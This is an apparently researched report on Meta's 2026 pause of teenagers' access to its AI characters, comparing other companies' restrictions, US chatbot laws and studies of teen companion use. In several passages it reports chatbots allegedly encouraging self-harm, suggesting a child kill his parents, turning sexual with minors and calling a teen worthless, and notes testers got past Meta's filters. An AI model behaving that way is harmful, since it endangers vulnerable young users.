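Other coverage described the pause as a retreat. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters* called it a "significant rollback." Landymore's Futurism article *Meta Just Quietly Admitted a Major Defeat on AI*, labeled "White Flag," criticized Meta for not yet delivering the controls promised for early 2026. It was still January, so Meta had not yet missed that deadline.

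*Meta hits pause on its AI characters for teens* (Mashable, 2026) made a better case by pointing to Meta's history. Meta had removed its celebrity personas in 2024, and in January 2025 it took down its AI character profiles after a backlash over perceived racism. The second removal cannot have ended the characters, because Common Sense Media's testers found some that Meta had made later that year. Still, the 2026 pause was at least the third time Meta had pulled back part of the product.

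### Was it a quiet retreat?

Oreskovic wrote that Meta had disclosed the pause "quietly," and Landymore used the same word. Meta added the news to the top of a three-month-old post, whose headline was still about empowering parents, instead of publishing a new one. It did so on a Friday, when companies reputedly release bad news to avoid attention.

Announcing the pause on a Friday is poor evidence that Meta wanted to avoid attention. Meta had also published its original plan for parental controls and its January 16 defence on Fridays, and it presumably wanted people to read both. The announcement came at 9 a.m. in California, which is noon in New York, when newsrooms are fully staffed.

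Meta shared the news with reporters, and TechCrunch probably heard it before the company published its update. Bloomberg's brief is timestamped 5:14 p.m. UTC, 14 minutes after Meta's update, and it already cited a TechCrunch story based on information from the company. That story included details missing from the update, such as the topics the new characters would cover. Vogel gave The Verge a statement the same day.

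The pause was quiet only in that Meta did not publish a separate post about it. Fortune's headline used the word "abruptly," which fairly describes the change from the October plan but not the closure itself, since Meta announced the closure weeks ahead.

When Meta paused teenagers' access in January, it was promising better characters for everyone, and adults could still use the existing ones. Calling the pause a retreat became more accurate in August, when Meta stopped people from making new characters.

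### Campaigners, officials and the case against the pause

Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, welcomed the pause but thought it far too weak. In Fairplay's *Statement on Instagram ‘Friend’ Counts and Meta Pausing AI Characters for Teens* (2026), issued on January 26, he asked why Meta had released the characters to teenagers before making sure they were safe. He wanted the pause to become permanent because he thought the characters' danger completely outweighed "whatever minor good they might do." He described Meta's approach as "half-measures and good PR" and urged Congress to pass a Kids Online Safety Act that includes a legal duty of care and does not override state laws.

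Golin also said it was good that Meta had recognized its characters were unsafe for minors. He inferred this from the pause. Meta had not said it, and its stated reason was about building software efficiently.

Meta had answered this kind of criticism a week before the pause, in its January 16 post. It accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of using "cherry-picked quotes" and said it had made many choices for teenagers' safety that could hurt its growth, such as making their accounts private by default. It also cited a federal survey in which the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with major depressive episodes fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024. Those figures cover adolescents in general, and Meta launched its first characters only in late 2023, so they are very weak evidence about chatbots.

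The pause also fell short of what Common Sense Media had demanded in August 2025, since that demand covered the assistant too.

The senators' letter of February 6 shows that the pause had not won Meta much goodwill in Congress, though the letter was not a response to it. According to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026), the senators asked why Meta had delayed private accounts for young users and how it handled reports of sex trafficking and child sexual abuse material. The pause did nothing to solve these older problems.

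The nonprofit ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* makes the clearest argument against a pause, though it was written before the pause, about Meta's October plan. It warns against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is, and argues that a single approach for everyone does not work because most young people have good experiences with chatbots and some have bad ones. By that reasoning, the October plan was better than the pause, which also cut teenagers off from harmless characters their parents approved of, such as a study coach.

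The objection has some merit, because the characters still open to teenagers in January were supposed to be the mild ones. But it depends on bad chats with those characters being rare, and Meta, which had the chats, published no figure on how often they occurred.

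## How other companies and lawmakers restricted minors' use of companion chatbots

Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors two months before Meta announced its pause, and OpenAI introduced age prediction in the same month as the pause. Several US states have since passed laws on chatbots and minors, which will limit how Meta can restore teenagers' access to its characters.

### Four methods and where they fail

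Companies restrict companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing friendship or romance, in four main ways, and they often combine them.

The bluntest restriction is to remove open-ended chat. Minors can no longer write whatever they like to a character and get an improvised answer, though the company may still offer them stories or videos. This prevents harmful replies however badly the model behaves, but it fails for minors whom the company mistakes for adults. It also ends harmless chats, and a teenager who misses them can find another service in minutes.

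With age prediction, a company keeps its chatbot open but moves anyone who seems to be under 18 into a restricted mode. The software may miss a teenager, or the restricted mode may let a harmful reply through. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company recognizes 85% of its teenage users and its restricted mode stops 90% of harmful replies. If the teenagers it misses get no protection, the company would stop about 77% of harmful replies to teenagers (0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765).

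Parental controls let each family decide what to allow, which makes sense when the same rules cover a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. But like Meta's supervision tools, they have no effect for teenagers whose parents never link an account.

Content limits let minors keep using the chatbot but restrict what it may say. A company that applies the limits to adults too doesn't need to know anyone's age. However, the limits depend entirely on the model and its filters, which The Wall Street Journal's testers regularly got past at Meta.

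### The deaths and lawsuits at Character.AI

Character.AI is a service where people chat with characters made by other users, including cartoon heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot. His family sued Character.AI in October 2024. The suit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On the day the family sued, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports.

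Two Texas families also sued over their children, aged 11 and 17. They claimed that a chatbot told one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). In Colorado, Juliana Peralta began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. McQue interviewed her mother, Cynthia Montoya, for *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

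In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the Setzer case and other families' lawsuits from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. Because the cases settled before trial, no jury decided whether the chats had contributed to the deaths.

### The ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and lowered that limit in steps. The company cited scrutiny from regulators as one reason, whereas Meta later attributed its own pause mainly to product development.

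Teenagers could keep their accounts and make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The main replacement for open-ended chat was Stories, a form of interactive fiction. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* argues that this format is psychologically safer than role-play because chatbots talk to users directly and can send unprompted messages. The article also doubts that Stories will satisfy users who had come to depend on the chatbots, though their dissatisfaction would be a weak reason to restore access.

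Character.AI's solution was more inventive than Meta's. It kept its characters available to teenagers but ended private conversations with them, while Meta removed its characters for teenagers but still let them talk privately with a chatbot. Character.AI's choice was the right one if the danger lies in the conversation.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step." She told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would check ages while protecting privacy, or addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off children emotionally dependent on its characters. She also pointed out that the design features that create this dependence remained for adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions about the age checks.

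### How Character.AI checks age

Character.AI first uses software to predict users' ages from their behaviour. If the software classifies someone as a minor, Character.AI immediately moves them to the restricted version. An adult who objects must prove their age, first by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. If the selfie is inconclusive, Persona asks for a government ID, PiunikaWeb reports. If the software's predictions are accurate, most adults never have to show a document.

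In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints from adults whom the age-check system had warned that they would lose access to chat. One was a paying subscriber who said they were 18. Another had been asked to verify their age but couldn't find the page for it in the app. Some errors are inevitable around the age of 18, when a few months decide which rules apply, but an appeal page that users cannot find is a mistake in the launch. The complaints do not show how common either problem was.

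### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

Character.AI also planned to sell its users' chats, and 42 attorneys general objected. Duncan (2026) reported in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that there were more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that children had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The data also included location details and the risk scores that the company had assigned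 to users it flagged. One bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was incorporated the day before Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. It would have faced no contractual limits on using or reselling the data.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million and that the sale would not include under-18 accounts or their data. The announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), does not say whether the company will delete the minors' data. Accounts that teenagers opened with an adult's birthday will presumably go to the buyer unless the company has identified them as minors' accounts. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

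The buyer has promised to maintain the current safety standards, but the industry's most thorough ban was only a company policy, and within a year it depended on a new owner's intentions. The company had asked the court to keep the identity of the new owner's financial backer secret.

### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. The company had come under pressure after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reports that his family sued, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach."

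OpenAI released parental controls that September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. They can also get an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. The teenager's version restricts graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role-play by default. Ten months later, Meta released comparable alerts for chats with its assistant.

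In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to find teenagers who had not given their real age. The prediction is based on signs such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it gives them the teenage version of ChatGPT. Adults can appeal through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

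Mistaking a teenager for an adult matters more as the adult version becomes more permissive. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes* notes that in October 2025 OpenAI reaffirmed a plan to let adults generate erotica. A 15-year-old whom the software misclassified would have access to that too.

Despite these measures, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

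### Google, Snap and xAI

Google and Snap let parents turn off their general chatbots, an option Meta's plan lacked. Since January 2024, parents who use Snapchat's Family Center have been able to stop its chatbot, My AI, from replying to their teenager. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts, where parents can turn Gemini off.

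xAI went in the other direction. In July 2025 it added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to its Grok app, while its terms admitted users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. A condition in the terms of service is the weakest kind of age check, because a teenager can accept it without telling anyone.

The table sets the main measures beside Meta's pause. The rows for Google and Snap describe the controls as the companies introduced them.

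| Company | Who is covered | What minors lose | How the company establishes age | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Teenagers it knows of or suspects | All AI characters, but not the assistant | Stated birthday and age prediction | No, until a new version is ready |
| Character.AI | Everyone it identifies as under 18 | Open-ended chat, but not stories or videos | Age prediction, then a selfie, then ID | No end date, but a buyer could reverse it |
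| OpenAI | Teenagers it knows of or suspects | Some content and role-play, but not the chatbot | Stated age and prediction, with Persona for appeals | No end date |
| Google | Children under 13 with a parent-managed account | Gemini, if a parent turns it off | Account set up by a parent | The parent decides |
| Snap | Teenagers linked to a parent | Replies from My AI, if a parent turns them off | Stated birthday and a linked parent | The parent decides |

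Meta cut teenagers' access more than OpenAI did but less than Character.AI did. Meta and Character.AI are hard to compare, because chatting with characters was Character.AI's whole business, whereas Meta could close its characters to teenagers and still keep nearly all of them as users.

### Attorneys general, the FTC and Congress

On August 25, 2025, 11 days after Reuters published Meta's chatbot standards, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They singled out Meta for approving romantic conversations with children and warned that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children. The letter had no legal force, but its signatories can sue under their states' consumer-protection laws. Many of these offices later settled with Meta over its social media platforms or opposed the sale of Character.AI's chats.

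The Federal Trade Commission followed on September 11 with orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry. It required the companies to answer but did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

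Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, began investigating Meta the day after the Reuters story. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, also wrote to the company. Semafor reported that Meta gave Schatz much the same answer it had given Reuters. Both senators later proposed laws.

### The GUARD Act and its rivals

Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Chatbots would have to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

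The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. Two months later, the full Senate still had not voted on it, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. If the bill does not pass both houses before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Hawley would have to reintroduce it.

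Schatz and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a milder bill, the CHATBOT Act. It would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The choice between the two bills resembles Meta's choice between its October 2025 plan and the pause.

The House passed a package of online safety bills that several senators called "toothless." A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of October, Levy still said Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

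### The state laws

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, 22 days before Meta announced its pause. Bellan (2025), in *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots*, describes it as the first state law to require safety protocols for companion chatbots. Four more state laws followed during the year.

| Law | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Tell users they are talking to an AI, remind minors every three hours, respond to signs of self-harm |
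| Washington HB 2225 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Remind minors every hour, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and eating disorders |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, prevent simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Establish every user's age or protect everyone as a minor, limit minors' chat time, alert parents to threats of self-harm |
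| New York S9051B | Starts January 1, 2027 | Keep 12 categories of "unsafe" features from minors and from users of unknown age |

SB 243 is a modest law. A reminder that an AI girlfriend is software may not change how a teenager feels about her after three hours together, because he already knows it. The law's more useful provision lets users sue if they can show a violation injured them, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*. Washington and Oregon also allow private lawsuits, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so enforcement there does not depend on whether an attorney general has the time and money to bring a case.

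Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers the Washington and Oregon laws a new generation of chatbot laws because they also regulate how companies design chatbots to hold people's attention. Oregon's law goes further on relationships. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* adds that companions are hard to distinguish from customer-service bots under both laws.

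California's second law, SB 1119, is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*, it requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similar bills in several states, including one in Hawaii that would apply certain duties only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Under a rule like that, a company has fewer duties if it avoids finding out which users are minors, a gap that SB 1119 closes.

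Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though the law could make the company liable for failing to act on a threat of self-harm. Elsewhere, McQue found, Google was helping to write chatbot safety laws while pushing for wording that would exempt some of its products.

New York's law is the strictest about what a chatbot may say. It bans a chatbot from suggesting to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also bans flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), and a court could shut the chatbot down. Gluck told Levy that several of the categories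 are broad or undefined, so it is hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from a violation. For example, a tutoring chatbot that tells a child "great question" might violate the ban on flattery.

### Which laws would bind Meta

If Meta reopened its characters to teenagers in January 2027, the laws of California, Washington, Oregon and New York would probably all apply to users in those states. Bellan names Meta among the companies that California's SB 243 covers. Washington defines a companion chatbot much as California does, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A persona that remembers earlier chats is close to what lawmakers meant to regulate.

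Oregon's law would matter most for a character that plays a devoted best friend. The New Mexico order would allow such a character, but Oregon's law would require Meta to prevent it from simulating emotional dependence.

New York could make it difficult to offer personas at all. Even the harmless basketball pundit expresses opinions, as a pundit must. Meta could argue that nobody mistakes an openly artificial pundit for a real person, and a court might agree. But Meta would find it hard to defend "Billie," which it marketed as a companion.

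New York's law would also cover Meta's AI assistant, whatever Meta does with its characters. The law applies to any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical help only if they cannot discuss anything else, and Meta's assistant will discuss almost anything. This is an interpretation of the law's text, as Bot Mutiny found no ruling that applies it to a specific product.

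Adam's Law would require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Meta's parental alerts might not meet this requirement, because Meta may have no way of contacting the parents of an unsupervised teenager.

None of these laws requires Meta to keep its AI characters closed to teenagers. The GUARD Act probably would, because it bans AI companions for minors outright. Federal policy could instead discourage state restrictions, since President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

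### The case against bans

ITIF argues that the GUARD Act would restrict speech, impose intrusive age checks, take the decision about chatbot use away from parents, and deny minors chatbots that could serve as tutors, coaches or therapists. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

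The speech objection could well succeed in court. Axios notes that many state laws on children's online safety have failed under the First Amendment. Teenagers also have a right to receive information and to express themselves. Supporters of restrictions reply that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could review the question. Rules on design, such as a ban on unprompted messages, are probably easier to defend than rules on which topics a chatbot may discuss, because they leave teenagers free to ask about anything.

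The privacy objection to Meta's age checks applies to chatbot bans too. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the same trade-off between checking ages reliably and protecting sensitive data. To address this, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not use a government ID and to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Character.AI sale suggests that privacy can also be a reason for a ban, since the most sensitive data in that auction were the chats themselves, and a company has no chats to sell from children who never used its chatbot.

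How many useful tools minors would lose depends on how broadly a law defines a companion. ITIF describes the bill as covering chatbots that show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support, which could include a patient maths tutor. ITIF's example of a therapist is less persuasive, because characters presented as therapists were among those that most alarmed the states investigating Character.AI. A law aimed at particular features would allow the tutor, but Meta would then have to make those features comply.

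ITIF's point about parents is also reasonable, since some will have good reasons for letting a 17-year-old use a companion. But parents who say chatbots harmed their children have asked Congress for strict safeguards, arguing that companies put profits first, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The family accounts in the CHATBOT Act would respect parents' choices, but they would have the same weakness as Meta's supervision tools.

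Some groups would rather make companies pay for harm than ban the product. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* would hold companies responsible for harm their chatbots cause, as a manufacturer is for a charger that starts a fire. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists claims that families can already try, such as defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Liability also protects adults and requires no age checks, but victims are compensated only after they have been hurt, and only if the company has money. The two winning bids for Character.AI's assets total a little over $52 million, and its other creditors will want a share. Meta could pay far more, so the threat of liability should affect its decision about the characters more than it affected a start-up's.

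## What is known about teenagers' use of AI companions and the effect of losing access

A pause like Meta's helps teenagers only if the characters were harming them and they do not switch to something worse. Researchers have measured fairly well how many teenagers use companion chatbots. They know much less about the harm, and even less about what happens when a company takes a companion away.

### How many teenagers use AI companions

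The best-known figures come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report on Common Sense Media's nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and counted ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions. Its instructions excluded homework helpers, but Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some respondents had counted ordinary chatbots anyway. He thought a lot of teenagers were still using companions even if the survey's figure was somewhat inflated.

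A third of all the teenagers used companions for some kind of social interaction, including practising conversations, but far fewer used one as a friend (9%) or for romance or flirting (8%). Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with their friends than with the AI, and 6% spent less.

The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that Brazilian teenagers used AI chatbots the most and French teenagers were the most sceptical, with Americans in between. A worldwide pause therefore probably affected more teenagers in some countries than in others.

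Common Sense Media's newer figures cover chatbots and companions together. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot."

None of these surveys gives a figure for teenagers' use of Meta's AI characters, and Meta did not say how many teenagers would lose access when it announced the pause. The number may have been small by then, since teenagers whose accounts listed their real birthdays could use only the limited group of characters.

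### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Children who use AI more often are lonelier on average. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey counted every kind of AI, including summaries in search results, so these figures are not for companions alone.

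The report gives two possible explanations. Lonely children may turn to AI for support, or heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use, such as a move to a new town that leaves a child with fewer friends and more free evenings. If children turn to AI because they are lonely, taking a companion away would remove a source of comfort without making them less lonely.

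In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey. Intensive users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

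The effect was very small. Zhang and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ from one another. One unit more of chatbot use went with 0.17 units less time in company, and each unit of company went with about 0.15 units more well-being:

0.17 × 0.15 ≈ 0.026

A large difference in chatbot use therefore predicted a drop in well-being of about a fortieth of a unit by this route. A few people could still be seriously harmed even though the average drop is this small.

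The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues accounted for earlier well-being, but they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone might have started chatting more because they had just lost touch with friends. More than 60% of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up, and the study was not specifically about teenagers.

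*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, is another year-long study, of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Zhang and colleagues cite it among the studies that link companions to problems such as greater loneliness. They also cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard.

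### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers decide at random who uses a chatbot. In a University of British Columbia experiment, first-semester students exchanged daily messages for two weeks with either a randomly chosen fellow student or a chatbot. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot. Writing one sentence a day in a journal also reduced loneliness by about 2%.

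Fortune (2026) describes the chatbot in that study as built to act like an "ideal friend." It also quotes the researcher Nicholas Epley, who found that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known the way talking to a person does.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, though people assigned a chatbot may become less attached than those who seek one out.

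These experiments provide little evidence that AI companions cure loneliness, and they don't show that using one for a few weeks does much harm. The results are also hard to generalize to 14-year-olds, because first-semester students are mostly 18 or older. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign a companion chatbot to children.

### What teenagers themselves describe

Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from what they write online. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers checked the software on 1,000 posts and found that about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

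Some of these users had used a chatbot to try out new pronouns before using them with people, or to practise telling a crush how they felt. Others had given up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Several reported that characters turned sexual against their wishes, in one case after the user had said they were under age.

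*What Parents Can See* (2026) compares forums for teenagers with forums for parents and finds that teenagers mention benefits more often than parents do, above all emotional support. One teenager realized through talking to a chatbot that what they had thought was bullying was sexual assault. Another used a chatbot as a therapist, and it told them they were worthless.

These accounts show that the same product can help one teenager and harm another, and a pause takes it away from both. They cannot show how common either experience is, because people with strong feelings are more likely to post.

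### When a companion changes or disappears

The best-known early case is Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without warning. The companions remained available, but users described them as "cold" and "lobotomized." When another app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals. These accounts appear in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which draws on a close reading of about 800 posts from Reddit forums on AI companions.

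People who gave their companion a name and called it "she" or "he" tended to grieve its loss, while those who treated it as software were mostly annoyed. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on it and move on. Those who thought it was reversible often kept trying to repair or restore the companion, and some couldn't stop.

If this holds for teenagers, Meta's promise that the pause was temporary may have made it harder for those who were attached to a character. Meta said the characters would return but not when, and more than ten months later they had not. It also said they would return in a "new version," which might not be the character the teenagers remembered.

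*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure such reactions. The researchers collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or ended a companion, including the restrictions on minors at Character.AI and Meta. For the 19 cases with a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit, they analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, using software to check each one for signs of distress. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

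The table shows how much the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress rose when the change began.

| Type of distress | Average case | Extra rise if users lost something that sustained the relationship | Extra rise if the company gave no help with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear difference |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear difference |
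| Loneliness | No clear change | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | No clear change | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The rises are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression beforehand (an invented number), an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 2.2%, or two more posts in every thousand. The estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

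The software measures language, not people's health. After a companion disappears, a forum fills with posts about loss, and software that looks at words and short phrases could misclassify some of them as signs of a crisis. Do and colleagues also left out most changes that had drawn no documented complaints, which makes the average change look worse.

Even so, a rise in suicidal language is serious enough that a company should plan for it. The company could let users export their chats, give them a last conversation or point them to mental health support. Meta mentioned none of these in its January announcement. It did give some weeks' notice, and Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss. But Meta put that notice in a blog post for parents, which few teenagers are likely to have seen.

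The 14-day limit matters most for judging a ban, because this method would miss any later effects. For example, a teenager might feel terrible for two weeks and then sleep better for a year. Stress did start to ease within the two weeks.

### Teenagers after Character.AI's ban

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the closest precedent for Meta's pause. Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered the ban necessary but reported that several users called it "absolute hell."

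The posts about age restrictions that Namvarpour and colleagues collected are more measured. Some writers wanted companies to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users, but leave the comforting and creative uses alone. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform when it asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified.

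Age checks can lead people to leave over privacy, as that last user's case shows. A company's records would count them in the same way as people who left because they no longer wanted a companion.

None of these studies followed the same teenagers from before the ban to after it, so they can't show whether those who lost access became more or less lonely or saw more of their friends. Character.AI's users had also chosen an app devoted to characters, and some reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on it. Most teenagers using Meta's characters were probably less attached to them, since they had come across them in an app they used for other things. A character used as a study coach is also easier to give up than one treated as a boyfriend.

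### Where blocked teenagers might go

Many of Meta's teenage users may have stopped using AI companions after the pause. In Robb and Mann's survey, the most common reasons for using companions were entertainment (30% of users) and curiosity about the technology (28%), and teenagers can find other entertainment on Instagram.

The easiest replacement was Meta's own assistant, which remained in the same apps and had missed signs of distress in several tests. ChatGPT was another obvious choice. A Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025 found that more of them used ChatGPT than any other chatbot, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that adults who lose a companion often rebuild it on another service by copying over its description and old chats, which a teenager could also do in a few minutes.

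Young people can also easily give a false birthday to get around age limits. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age limits as weakly enforced and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still gain access. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

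Substitution could cancel out the benefit of the pause or even reverse it. Suppose that a share *s* of the teenagers who lost the characters move to a service that is *k* times as harmful to each of them, and that the rest stop using companions and come to no harm from stopping. Then:

harm after the pause ÷ harm before it = *s* × *k*

If a quarter of the teenagers move to another service, the pause reduces harm as long as that service is less than four times as harmful as the characters they lost. Teenagers with their real birthdays on their accounts lost only mild characters, such as a study coach. If a study coach does almost no harm, many other chatbots could easily be four times as harmful. The worst case is a teenager who opens an account with an adult's birthday and gets access to every character available to adults instead of the limited group.

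The balance of benefit and harm looks better for teenagers who had claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software identified as teenagers. They lost access to the adult catalogue, including its romantic characters, and would have trouble finding a substitute several times worse. The pause may therefore have done the most good for the teenagers who are hardest for Meta to identify.

### What Meta would have to publish

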